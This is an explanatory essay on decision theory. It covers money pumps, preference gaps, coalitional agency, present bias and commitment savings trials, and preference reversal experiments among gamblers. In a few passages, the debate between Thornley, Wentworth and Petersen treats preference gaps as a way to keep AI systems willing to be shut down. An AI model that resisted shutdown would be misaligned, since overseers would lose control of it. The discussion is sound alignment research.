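One critic replied that every theorem has assumptions, and that a plain English summary can't list them all. The critic also offered a small theorem of the kind Thornley said was missing. If an agent puts a price on every move from one situation to another, and nobody can money-pump it, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The critic acknowledged that an agent with a price for every move already has no gaps in its preferences. They agreed on the substance but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. The possibility of gaps matters for the professor's case too, because Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence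 and continuity all assume completeness.

Gustafsson discusses a separate money pump for completeness, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested. In the pizza case, an agent with the pair's preferences starts with pepperoni and can swap it for anchovy. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. It can then swap anchovy for mushroom, and it may accept again because it has no preference between those either. It ends up with mushroom, which it likes less than pepperoni.

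This pump is weaker than the professor's because the agent may refuse either trade, while the professor's preferences forced him to make each of his. Thornley proposes that the agent avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has traded pepperoni for anchovy will keep the anchovy rather than trade it for mushroom.

This policy resembles the professor's resolute plan, but it is easier to defend. The professor had to refuse a contract he preferred, whereas the diner only has to refuse mushroom in favour of anchovy, between which it has no preference. Thornley shows that an agent following this policy never has to refuse an option in favour of a worse one, provided that its preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the policy forbids mushroom because the agent has turned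 down pepperoni. Any option worse than mushroom is also worse than pepperoni, so the policy forbids that too. The agent also always has a permitted option, because it would not have turned something down if every result of doing so had been worse.

### Short-sighted vetoes

John and David's veto rule also stops this pump, since John would refuse to trade pepperoni for anchovy and David would refuse to trade anchovy for mushroom. The rule fails only on the improving series, from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni. Thornley therefore argues that the loss comes from using the preferences short-sightedly, not from the gaps in them.

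His alternative is to compare whole series of trades. The agent rules out any series if another available series leads to a result that is at least as good on each of its utility functions and better on at least one. It then picks arbitrarily from what remains. A pair that foresees both offers will never stop at mushroom, because pepperoni is available and both people prefer it. The pair may stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, and the contract would not improve either result.

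For two actual people, though, the drawback of this rule is that it lets them stop at anchovy, which John likes less than the mushroom pizza they started with. He would have good reason to keep his veto until David promised to accept the second swap, and that promise is part of the contract. The rule suits a single agent with gaps better, since the agent doesn't need to guard against one part of itself breaking a promise to another.

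Thornley also argues that a short-sighted agent would have no reason to reform. If the pair doesn't know that pepperoni would have followed anchovy, it doesn't know it has missed anything, just as someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket doesn't know it would have won. If the pair does know, it can follow his rule. The contract argument therefore only works if a far-sighted designer sets up a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that such a designer may have reason to fill gaps, but human designers could choose to leave them open.

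Even a designer can't always reduce the chance of a dominated result by filling a gap. Suppose a short-sighted agent must choose between law and music. Choosing music would lead to an offer of a slightly better job in law with probability ½, and choosing law would lead to an offer of a slightly better job in music with probability ½. An agent that chooses law with probability *p* misses an improvement on its own choice with probability ½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − *p*), which is always ½, so making it always choose law, or always choose music, doesn't lower that probability.

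Wentworth replied that foresight isn't enough, because an agent often can't know which trades it will get. When someone offers John and David anchovy, they may not know whether pepperoni will follow. He suspected that small examples with a fixed list of offers hide this problem, and that gaps would do more harm in a world with many possible trades. He also noted that the agents in Thornley's examples were at best indifferent to keeping their gaps. Thornley concedes that a gap gives an agent no obvious reason to protect it, and he regards this as a serious limitation of his plan for AI systems.

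When later offers are uncertain, Thornley treats the first swap as a gamble. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that pepperoni will follow. Swapping mushroom for anchovy then gives John an average of 1.5 points and David 2.75, while keeping mushroom gives John 2 and David 1. The pair has a gap between the gamble and the mushroom pizza, so Thornley doesn't count either choice as dominated.

Another critic objected that keeping mushroom looks bad when we consider each case separately. If the second offer comes, the pair has mushroom when it could have had pepperoni. If it doesn't come, the pair has mushroom instead of anchovy, which it doesn't jointly prefer. This objection relies on the principle that one gamble is better than another if it never does worse and sometimes does better, counting unranked results as "not worse". Thornley shows that the principle produces cycles. Suppose someone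 prefers neither a music career nor a law career, and small changes in salary don't change that. By the principle, music is better than a gamble between slightly lower-paid music and slightly higher-paid law. That gamble is better than law. Law is better than a gamble between slightly lower-paid law and slightly higher-paid music, and that second gamble is better than music.

Philosophers who accept gaps still disagree about what should replace this principle. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) defend a weaker dominance principle, Competitiveness, and reject a rival theory, prospectism, because it conflicts with Competitiveness. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, over a rich enough range of options, an agent with gaps can't satisfy both independence and Negative Dominance. Negative Dominance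 is the requirement that an agent prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second.

This example shows why they clash. Suppose a half-and-half pizza gives each man 5 points, while each man's favourite gives him 8 and the other man 0. Both prefer the half-and-half to a coin toss between the favourites, which is worth an average of 4 points to each. But they have no joint preference between the half-and-half and either favourite, so under Negative Dominance they can't jointly prefer the half-and-half to the coin toss. Judging gambles by each man's expected utility satisfies independence but violates Negative Dominance here. Gaps in preferences may therefore cause problems with gambles even if they never cause a sure loss.

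### Petersen's result

Petersen (2023) defends gaps more formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He proves that an agent with gaps can guarantee that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, if it follows a suitable rule. At each point, the agent considers the plans that its preferences allow and picks any that wasn't already worse than another available plan at an earlier point. As with Thornley's policy, the earlier comparison only breaks ties and never makes the agent choose against a preference.

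The proof requires only that no chain of options, each at least as good as the one before, leads back to its start if any step is a strict preference. This condition is weaker than full transitivity. The set of plans must be finite, and Petersen assumes for simplicity that the agent's probabilities are precise. For an agent that makes a new plan at every step, he also assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof doesn't need that assumption for an agent that reasons backwards from its last choice.

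This answers the claim that gaps must lead to dominated strategies, but the rule might still fill the gaps over time, because each option the agent turns down limits what it may choose later. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it doesn't occur when the agent knows all the possibilities in advance. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but it didn't prefer hay when it set off.

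An agent's earlier choices can limit it more seriously when it comes across possibilities it had never considered. Petersen proves a bound on these limits for options that divide into classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. The agent can still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes. This result doesn't cover John and David, because their toppings don't divide this way. They can compare pepperoni with sausage and sausage with anchovy, but not pepperoni with anchovy.

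Wentworth objected that Petersen had defined the problem away. In his view, an agent following the rule picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete, so the trammelling still happens, but all at once. For an AI system that people want to be able to shut down, he cares about what the system does, even if it could equally well have picked a different plan.

Petersen answered that one choice reveals too little. If an agent with the pair's preferences can choose mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy, it will take either pepperoni or anchovy. A utility function that ranks those two equally predicts this correctly. If the options are instead pepperoni, anchovy and anchovy on a better base, the same utility function predicts that the agent will always take the improved anchovy, but an agent with a gap may well take pepperoni. A model with the gap predicts both cases correctly.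 We can usually find a utility function that fits a single choice after the fact, but this is less useful than predicting the next one.

The exchange left open whether such an agent would keep its gaps in a rich environment, where it has many chances to give something up to get one outcome over another. Petersen thinks his results give some grounds for optimism, but he hadn't yet combined his rule with the other requirements in Thornley's proposal.

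### What can block the contract

Whatever is true of single agents, two people with vetoes can gain from a contract, but they might still fail to sign one. Most economists think that real markets do not behave like a single utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell reply that either markets are closer to one than economists think, or someone should be able to make money by arranging the missing contracts. A third possibility is that the gains may be too small to justify arranging the contracts. Two people choosing a pizza would probably not bother to draw up a randomised agreement for an average gain of a twentieth of a point each.

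Private information can also prevent a deal. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and can't be sure that a trade would benefit both, no voluntary arrangement can guarantee that they trade whenever it would, unless someone subsidises it. The pizza contract partly avoids this problem, because the version that keeps anchovy equally common requires the men to know each other's rankings and the likely offers, but not how strongly either man feels. Other contracts, however, divide the gains differently. In the example with three offers, John does better if both vetoes are lifted outright, and David does better with the randomised version. Each therefore has a reason to exaggerate his dislikes, and the negotiation could fail.

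The men might also disagree about which offers to expect. If David thinks pepperoni will turn up far more often than John does, a contract that John considers balanced will look like a loss to David. But disagreement also gives people something to bet on. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what an efficient joint policy looks like when two parties have different beliefs. A policy is efficient if no other policy would make one party better off without making the other worse off, where each party judges by its own beliefs.

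*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets 30 points from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, and neither cares about its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If they split it, each gets 20. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

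A robot that gives Alice's points a fixed weight *r* and Bob's a weight 1 − *r* can't carry out this policy. Once the robot sees the cake, it values giving it all to Alice at 30*r*, splitting it at 20, and giving it all to Bob at 30(1 − *r*). Giving it all to Alice is best only if *r* is at least two thirds, and giving it all to Bob is best only if *r* is at most one third, so no single weight allows both. John Harsanyi had proved that an efficient policy maximises a sum with fixed weights, but his theorem assumes that the parties have the same beliefs.

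Critch showed that when beliefs differ, an efficient policy must multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine later observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake changes them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so the robot gives Alice the whole cake. The calculation looks like Bayes' rule, but the weights measure how much each party's interests count. The policy must also use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action will serve that party.

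John and David could use the same idea. Their contract could give more say to whichever of them predicts the offers better, and each would expect to benefit. But they would no longer have one fixed ranking of pizzas, because their choice between anchovy and pepperoni would depend on who had been right so far. A utility function still exists if we describe the situation differently. Critch proves that an efficient policy is the best policy for an imaginary agent that doesn't know whether it lives in the world as Alice sees it, with her utilities, or in the world as Bob sees it, with his. But to predict what this agent will do, we would need to know both parties' beliefs and everything the robot has observed.

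These results assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and have stopped changing their minds in response to them. This is demanding, because learning that Bob is 90% sure of a green cake would make many people in Alice's position less sure of a red one. The policy must also be binding, because if a red cake appears, Bob gets nothing and would want to return to an even split.

### Remaining a coalition

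Keeping agreements is even harder inside a single agent, where no court can enforce them. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo (2024) suggests that an agent's goals may remain a coalition and never merge into a single maximiser. He makes three assumptions. First, the goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and look after their own interests. Second, the agent also has a goal of making its other goals more systematic, and has to bargain with them over how far to go. Third, outside pressures affect each side's bargaining strength but don't decide the outcome. Under these assumptions, the agent's goals change over time, but the later goals depend heavily on the initial ones, because an early goal can secure lasting influence before cleverer ones appear.

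Ngo acknowledges that later versions of an agent will be tempted to break promises made by earlier, less informed ones. His tentative answer is that an agent that breaks its past self's promises has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. Keeping them also often takes few of the agent's resources, since a more capable agent has more to spare. He says he respects the wishes of his own younger selves, and he also cites the United States, a union that has had to balance the rights of its states against the benefits of central power.

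A lasting coalition might not maximise expected utility even if its preferences had no gaps. Ngo draws on Scott Garrabrant, who rejects the independence axiom and argues that bargains between agents needn't satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Fairness is one reason. If John and David must choose between John's favourite pizza and David's, and consider the two equally good for the pair, they may still prefer to toss a coin because it gives each a chance of getting his favourite. Independence rules this out, since it implies that a gamble between two equally good options is exactly as good as either. We could restore independence by counting the fairness of the toss as part of the outcome, but then the utility function would have to cover how the pair chose the pizza as well as what they ate. Ngo calls his proposal speculative and lists finding an axiom to replace independence as an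 open problem.

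## A saver whose choice changes as the date comes near

One person's desires can also conflict from one day to the next. Suppose a saver counts money at its full value if she can have it immediately, and at half its value if she has to wait, whether for a day or a year. Economists call this present bias. On Monday she can choose between $10 on Tuesday and $15 on Wednesday. Both payments are in the future, so the $10 is worth 5 to her and the $15 is worth 7.5, and she plans to wait for the $15. On Tuesday the $10 is immediate and worth 10, while the $15 is still worth 7.5, so she takes the $10.

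She learned nothing new overnight, so only the date can explain the reversal. Her preferences contain no cycle or gap on either day, but her utility functions on Monday and Tuesday rank the options differently.

A trader can profit from this. Suppose that on Monday the saver owns a claim to $10 on Tuesday, and the trader offers to swap it for a claim to $15 on Wednesday. The swap raises the value of what she holds from 5 to 7.5. She doesn't discount a fee she pays immediately, so she will pay up to $2.50 for the swap. On Tuesday the trader offers her $10 in cash for the $15 claim. This raises the value of what she holds from 7.5 to 10, so she will again pay up to $2.50. She ends up with the $10 she would have received anyway, less almost $5 in fees. Like the professor with his contracts, she would have done better to refuse every offer.

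### Why a constant discount rate prevents the reversal

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who makes the best plan today will still want to follow it later, if everything turns out as expected. He separated two reasons for giving a date more or less weight. Champagne on 26 September may matter more to someone because that day is his birthday, and this reason stays the same as the day approaches. It may also matter less because the day is far off, and only this second reason can make him change his mind, since it weakens as the day gets closer.

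A saver who discounts delayed payments at a constant rate won't change her choice as the date comes near. Suppose each day of delay multiplies the value of a payment by *k*. On Monday, the $10 is worth 10*k* and the $15 is worth 15*k*². On Tuesday, they are worth 10 and 15*k*. Both of Tuesday's values are Monday's divided by *k*, so their order can't change.

| How the saver discounts | Monday's values ($10, $15) | Tuesday's values ($10, $15) | What she does |
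|---|---|---|---|
| Everything later counts half | 5, 7.5 | 10, 7.5 | Plans to wait, then takes the $10 |
| Each day of delay halves the value | 5, 3.75 | 10, 7.5 | Plans to take the $10 and does |
| Each day of delay removes a tenth | 9, 12.15 | 10, 13.5 | Plans to wait and does |

A saver who discounts at a constant rate is consistent but may still be impatient. If each day of delay halves a reward's value, she cares very little about rewards a week away, but her choice between two rewards doesn't change as their dates come near.

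Strotz also proved the converse. If people discount a date only for how far away it is, a constant rate is the only pattern that guarantees they will stick to their plans. In his model, a person spreads a fixed stock of spending over a period. The best plan makes the last dollar spent equally valuable at every date, after discounting. When the person reconsiders later, the remaining dates are closer, so their weights have changed. The rest of the old plan is sure to remain best only if those weights have all changed by the same factor, which happens only with a constant rate. Strotz saw no reason for people to start out with one. He supposed that most are born giving too much weight to the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan consistently.

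### Overlooking the reversal, planning around it, or preventing it

Strotz described three ways people with this problem behave, and a third payment helps to tell them apart. Suppose the saver can also take $6 on Monday. On Monday, she values the $6 at 6, Tuesday's $10 at 5, and Wednesday's $15 at 7.5.

A naive saver doesn't expect to change her mind. She turns down the $6 because she means to wait for the $15, but on Tuesday she takes the $10, the result she ranked worst of the three on Monday. Strotz called such people spendthrifts.

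A saver who foresees the reversal can choose the best plan among those she will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. She knows that if she waits she will take the $10, so she compares the $6, worth 6 to her now, with the $10, worth 5, and takes the $6. She ends up with less money than the naive saver but does better by Monday's ranking.

The third saver commits herself on Monday by arranging things so that she can't take the $10, and she gets the $15. On Monday, the $15 is worth $1.50 more to her than the $6, so she would pay up to $1.50 for the arrangement. Strotz did something similar when he had his university spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest. He thought people would commit themselves more often if they were less uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, because uncertainty makes it valuable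 to keep options open.

The saver who plans around the reversal always does what she planned, but no utility function over the three payments fits her choices. With all three on offer, she takes the $6. If the $10 weren't available, she would wait for the $15, because nothing would tempt her on Tuesday. A utility function would have to give the $6 a higher number than the $15 to fit the first choice, and a lower number to fit the second. Strotz argued that a consistent planner in his model acts like someone with a constant discount rate, but later economists found that such planners match ordinary utility maximisers only under certain conditions. The trader still can't exploit her, because she would foresee his second swap and refuse the first. He could sell her the $15 claim only by promising not to buy it back, and then she would keep what she paid for.

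### Savings accounts with locks and penalties

Some people pay for restrictions on themselves, or accept them for nothing in return. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment at a rural bank in the Philippines with an account that paid ordinary interest but didn't allow withdrawals until clients reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The researchers randomly divided 1,777 current and former clients into three groups. The bank offered the account to the first group, made a similar sales visit to the second without offering it, and left the third alone. Of the 710 people offered the account, 202 accepted. After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the first group than in the third, a difference equal to about four fifths of the average starting balance.

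This average came from a minority of clients. Half of the new accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, since a lock on withdrawals doesn't make anyone deposit more. The offer didn't raise average savings by significantly more than the sales visit alone, although it made people about 6 percentage points more likely to increase their savings.

The survey tested for present bias by asking people to choose between a smaller sum today and a larger one in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. About 27.5 percent were more patient about the distant choice, as present bias predicts, but 19.8 percent were more patient about the near one. The researchers attributed most of the second group's answers to noise. If mistakes are equally likely in both directions, much of the first group's answers could be noise too. However, women who reversed in the direction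 of present bias were more likely to open the account, while reversals in the other direction did not predict who would open one.

Some clients may have wanted the lock to keep their money from other people, such as a husband. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when they received the offer. But keeping money from husbands can't be the whole explanation, because single women were at least as likely as married women to open an account.

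The same bank later offered smokers a harsher contract, in a trial by Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010). Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only 83 of the 781 smokers offered the contract signed up, and about two thirds of them failed, losing an average of 277 pesos. Even so, the 781 smokers, including those who declined, were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass a surprise test a year after the start. In the control group, 9 to 15 percent had quit by then, depending on how one counts the people who didn't take the test.

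By the time of the surprise test, the bank had returned the deposits or given them away, so nobody had money at stake. Giné and colleagues suggest that a temporary commitment can help people form good habits. If so, the contract changed what some smokers wanted and eventually removed the conflict.

### When the penalty is too small

With so many people failing, commitment might harm many of those who choose it. The economist Anett John tested this in *When Commitment Fails* (2018), with 913 people and a different Philippine bank. Half could open an account that required regular deposits and charged a penalty they had chosen if they defaulted. A quarter could open a locked account like the one in the earlier trial, and the rest were offered neither. Of those offered the regular-deposit account, 27 percent accepted. The offer raised savings by an average of 429 pesos per person. Offering the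 locked account raised them by 148 pesos, close to the effect in the earlier trial. But 55 percent of the people who opened the regular-deposit account defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

John's explanation is that people know they have a problem but underestimate it. Consider the saver choosing between $10 on Tuesday and $15 on Wednesday. On Tuesday she will value later money at half its amount, so the $15 will be worth $7.50 to her, and only a penalty of more than $2.50 will stop her from taking the $10. But suppose that on Monday she expects to value later money at 60 percent. She then expects the $15 to be worth $9 to her and thinks a penalty just over $1 will be enough. She doesn't set it higher because an illness or a lost wage might force her to take the $10 anyway. On Tuesday, the $10 minus the penalty is worth almost $9 to her, and the $15 is worth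 only $7.50. She takes the $10, pays the penalty and ends up worse off than if she had never committed. If she had been more confident and expected to value later money at 70 percent, she would have expected to wait without a penalty and wouldn't have agreed to one.

Two findings support this explanation. Most clients either stopped right after opening the account or completed the whole plan, whereas unexpected expenses would probably have made people drop out at every stage. People who seemed more aware of their bias were also less likely to sign up, chose larger penalties when they did, and defaulted less often. But John had to infer this awareness indirectly, from survey answers about temptation.

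Gym memberships are a weaker commitment, because paying in advance makes each visit free but adds no charge for staying at home. According to John's review of earlier work, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2006) found that fewer than 20 percent of members on monthly contracts, and fewer than 25 percent on annual ones, went often enough to make membership cheaper than paying by the visit. The average member could have saved $600 by paying for each visit. Some members had probably overestimated how often they would go, while others may have hoped that free visits would encourage them to go.

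The same review compares how many people accepted different commitments and how many followed through:

| Commitment | Accepted | Followed through | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a savings target to unlock an account | 28% (including accounts locked until a date) | 10% within a year | Savings stay locked |
| Make regular deposits | 27% | 45% | 150–300 pesos |
| Stop smoking | 11% | 34% | The deposit |
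| Never go 14 days without a gym visit | 12% | 63% | $58 on average |
| Win a bet on losing weight | Everyone studied had bet | 20% | $143 on average |
| Meet a target for data entry | 36% | 97.4% | Half the day's pay |

The data-entry workers did best, probably because the penalty was large and they chose cautious targets. Their contract paid less than the ordinary one if they missed the target and no more if they met it, so judged by pay alone it was a dominated option. But a worker who expects to slack off may still have good reason to choose it, so choosing it doesn't by itself show that someone has chosen badly.

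Failing to reach a target doesn't always mean the commitment did harm, since a smoker who fails the test may still have smoked less. J-PAL (2021), a research centre that studies poverty, reviewed 12 randomised trials of 21 commitment savings products and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

A commitment can work even when people are free to abandon it. In a scheme called Save More Tomorrow, American employees agreed in advance to save part of their future pay rises, and could leave at any time. The average savings rate of those who joined rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent, perhaps because most people never got round to leaving. But UCLA Anderson Review describes a later experiment with more than 5,000 employees in which offering the chance to commit to future saving backfired, and links this to how urgent saving seemed.

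### Whose ranking wins

If the saver locks away the $10, she will do on Tuesday what she preferred on Monday. Commitment therefore makes Monday's utility function a better predictor of what she does, at least where the contract applies. But it doesn't bring her two rankings any closer together, since on Tuesday she would still take the $10 if she could. Strotz remarked that people who commit themselves should expect to regret it at some point, because otherwise they would have had no reason to commit.

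The two men sharing a pizza could both expect to gain from their contract, but the saver's lock gives her 2.5 more by Monday's values and 2.5 less by Tuesday's. The lock favors her Monday values only because they came first, and it doesn't reconcile them with her Tuesday values.

A deal that suits her on both days would have to give her something on Tuesday too. Suppose a bank offers to replace the $15 with $8 on Tuesday and $5 on Wednesday, keeping $2 for itself. On Monday this is worth 6.5 to her, which is more than the 5 she can expect without a lock. On Tuesday it is worth 10.5, which is more than the 10 she would get by taking the cash. Given a choice between this offer and the $10, she prefers the offer on both days, so she doesn't need a lock.

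Some economists defend Monday's ranking as the fairer one. John judges people's welfare by how they rank the outcomes before any of the money is immediate, because that ranking doesn't favour any one period. The saver would also agree with Monday's ranking on Wednesday, when she would rather have $15 than have spent $10 the day before. But she is impartial on Monday only because none of the money arrives that day. If she could choose between $10 on Monday and $15 on Tuesday, she would take the $10.

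Commitments can also favour the present. Someone who buys a car on credit gets the pleasure now and commits herself to paying later. Strotz therefore trusted people to make binding decisions about dates at least a couple of years away, but worried about commitments that begin with an immediate reward. He doubted that the question of what a person really wants has an answer. He called a person over time "an infinity of individuals", and compared them to brothers who take turns controlling a family estate, each with his own view of how to share it.

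### Plans without a lock

Strotz also held that it is irrational to follow a plan merely because it used to be the best one. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave plans a larger role in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that people need them because they have limited time to think and must coordinate what they do now with what they and others will do later. Once the saver has decided to wait for the $15, she can arrange to buy something with it on Wednesday and stop thinking about the choice. This works only if she doesn't keep reopening the question, though an unexpected bill would be a good reason to reconsider. The plan settles what she will do even if her desires still conflict. It can do the same for someone with a preference gap. A person who can't rank law against music still gains by choosing one and training for it, because if she keeps switching she could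 end up with neither career.

In later work, Bratman applied this to temptation. He argued that people who plan should care about how they will see their choice once the plan is complete. On Wednesday the saver will be glad if she waited and sorry if she didn't, which gives her some reason on Tuesday to wait, even though she would rather have the $10. This is narrower than the professor's resolute choice, because it depends on what she will later regret and not only on having made the plan. A critic could reply that her ranking on Wednesday has no more authority than her ranking on Tuesday. Bratman's answer depends on her seeing herself as one person carrying out a plan over several days. If she does, we can use her plan and how rarely she reconsiders to predict that she will wait, whereas the values of 10 and 7.5 that she gives the payments on Tuesday would lead us to expect her to take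 the $10.

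## Gamblers who are shown their own inconsistencies

The saver's ranking changed as a date came near. A person's ranking can also change with the question we ask, even within the hour. Suppose we offer a gambler a choice of two bets. The safer bet gives her an 80 percent chance of $4 and the long shot a 20 percent chance of $16, so each pays $3.20 on average. When we ask which she would rather play, she picks the safer bet. When we ask for the lowest price at which she would sell each one, she says $3 for the safer bet and $5 for the long shot. Psychologists call this pattern preference reversal, and many people show it.

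If she will also buy at the prices she named, a trader can use her as a money pump. He sells her the long shot for $5, lets her swap it for the safer bet, and buys the safer bet back for $3. She again owns neither bet, and she has $2 less. She might refuse the first trade, because people usually demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. But if she already owns the long shot, she can lose without buying anything. She will swap it for the safer bet and sell that for $3, which is $2 less than the lowest price she said she would take for the long shot.

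Her answers form a cycle. She prefers the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to $4 in cash, and the $4 to the safer bet. Yet she may never have held all three preferences at once. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, points out that she may evaluate a bet one way when she chooses and another way when she names a price. That would violate procedure invariance, the assumption that a person's ranking doesn't depend on the method used to find it out. She would then have two rankings, each perhaps consistent and with its own utility function, and which one we see would depend on the question we ask.

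### Choosing by the odds and pricing by the prize

The psychologists who discovered the reversal had predicted it. They had noticed that people chose between bets mostly by the probabilities but priced them mostly by the amounts of money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, therefore designed pairs of bets to make people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. One pair offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 or a 33 percent chance of winning $16, and each bet also carried a chance of a small loss.

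In their first experiment, 173 students chose between bets and, after an hour of other work, named selling prices for imaginary tickets to play them. The students chose the safer bet about half the time. In every pair where they had chosen it, 127 of them put a higher price on the long shot. They rated their preferences as strongly when their prices contradicted their choices as when they didn't, so they weren't indifferent. Their prices averaged 7 cents below expected value for the safer bets and $3.56 above it for the long shots.

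In one further experiment, 66 students said how much they would pay for a bet, and in another, 14 students played for real money. The figures below are percentages of all pairs of answers.

| Experiment | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets, selling prices | 42.5 | 3.1 | 54.4 |
| Imaginary bets, buying prices | 27.1 | 12.7 | 60.2 |
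| Real bets, selling prices | 32.1 | 4.8 | 63.1 |

Buying prices were much lower, especially for the long shots, which removed some of the reversals. The reversals that remained are also slightly weaker evidence of inconsistency. Someone who pays for a bet is poorer by that amount whether or not she wins, so a utility function with the right shape can allow her to choose one bet but offer more for the other. No utility function can allow this for selling prices, where the reversals were most common.

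The experiment with buying prices used 49 pairs of bets, enough to show what affected people's choices and what affected their prices. People chose the safer bet 73 percent of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, but only 34 percent of the time when the safer bet did. The size of the loss had no such effect on their prices. Raising the long shot's prize relative to the safer bet's increased the price people put on the long shot but had almost no effect on their choices.

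Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting with the prize, which is already an amount of money, and adjusting it downwards for everything else. The adjustment should be small for a bet that nearly always wins and large for a long shot, but people don't adjust enough for the long shot. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so the prize has less influence. One student said his assessment of the long shot changed when he saw it alone, because he was no longer comparing it with anything.

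Careless answers would also produce contradictions, so Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which carelessness was the only cause. In the model, each person truly prefers the safer bet with probability *p* and sometimes misreports this preference, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. The observed answers determine the value of *p* × (1 − *p*), which cannot exceed 0.25, but fitting the three experiments would require values of 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. The closest possible value occurs when *p* is one half. The model then predicts that the two kinds of reversal will be equally common, but in the first experiment one was nearly fourteen times as common as the other.

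### Economists try to get rid of it

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted that the result had anything to do with economics and, according to Braga's review, designed their 1979 experiments to discredit it. People playing imaginary bets had no reason to think hard, and people playing many real ones might have changed their attitude to risk as their winnings grew. Grether and Plott paid one group a flat $7. A second group played or sold bets for real money, but only one randomly chosen answer counted, so nobody's winnings built up. When they named prices, people in the flat-fee group contradicted 56 percent of their choices of the safer bet, compared with 70 percent in the real-money group.

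The prices came from a procedure designed to reward honesty. The gambler names her lowest selling price, and a random device then generates an offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells for that amount, and otherwise she plays the bet. Misstating her price can only hurt her, since she might miss an offer she would have liked or sell too cheaply. People used to haggling might still inflate their prices out of habit, so Grether and Plott ran a version in which they asked for the exact sum that would leave people indifferent between the money and the bet. The reversals were about as frequent as before.

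This defence of the procedure assumes that the gambler satisfies the independence axiom, a gap that apparently nobody noticed for over a decade. When she names a price, a random offer determines whether she sells the bet or plays it, so she is choosing between complicated gambles. Someone who violates the axiom may do best by naming a price that differs from the bet's value to her. Some reversals could therefore come from a violation of independence, without any cycle in the gambler's preferences.

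Other economists reduced the reversals but didn't eliminate them. Werner Pommerehne and two colleagues multiplied the stakes by a hundred in play money and divided 2,000 real Swiss francs among 84 people according to their play winnings. The share of contradicted choices was 45 percent, compared with 67 percent for the same pairs of bets in the earlier experiment. Several earlier subjects had told Robert Reilly they didn't believe the money was real, so he put $4 in cash on each person's desk at the start. He also told some people the expected value of every bet. Reversals became less common but were still frequent. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including on bets that lose money on average.

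Researchers still dispute how much of this reflects unstable preferences. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed existing experiments and found that rewarding truthful answers brings prices and choices closer together. They argue that, with such rewards, a model of stable preferences plus mistakes fits the data as well as any model could. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, timed the choices and found that people took longer over those they later contradicted. They attribute the contradictions to imprecise judgments of the bets combined with a tendency to overprice long shots. If they are right, many of these gamblers have vague preferences and price bets badly, which is a different fault from the professor's firm preference for each new contract.

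### Taking their money

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 people who had reversed their preferences while playing for real money, and urged them to resolve the contradiction. They had already gone through every choice and price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the interviewer explained how she could use them as a money pump. Two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers expressed how they felt. The interviewer pressed harder as people resisted, so some of the nine who changed their answers may have done so to end the conversation.

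In one interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student preferred a bet with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points to one with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600. But he had priced the safer bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. He agreed to pay 550 points for the long shot and swapped it for the safer bet, at which point he noticed he was losing money. He then sold the safer bet back for 401 points, which left him 149 points down.

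He saw three ways to make his choices consistent and liked none of them. He couldn't sensibly raise his price for the safer bet, because 400 points was the most it could pay. He could cut his price for the long shot to 399, but he said that would be "just to make myself look rational", since he wouldn't sell it for so little. Or he could choose the long shot, which he knew he would enjoy less. He accepted that the pump worked and said he might change something, but he needed more time to decide what.

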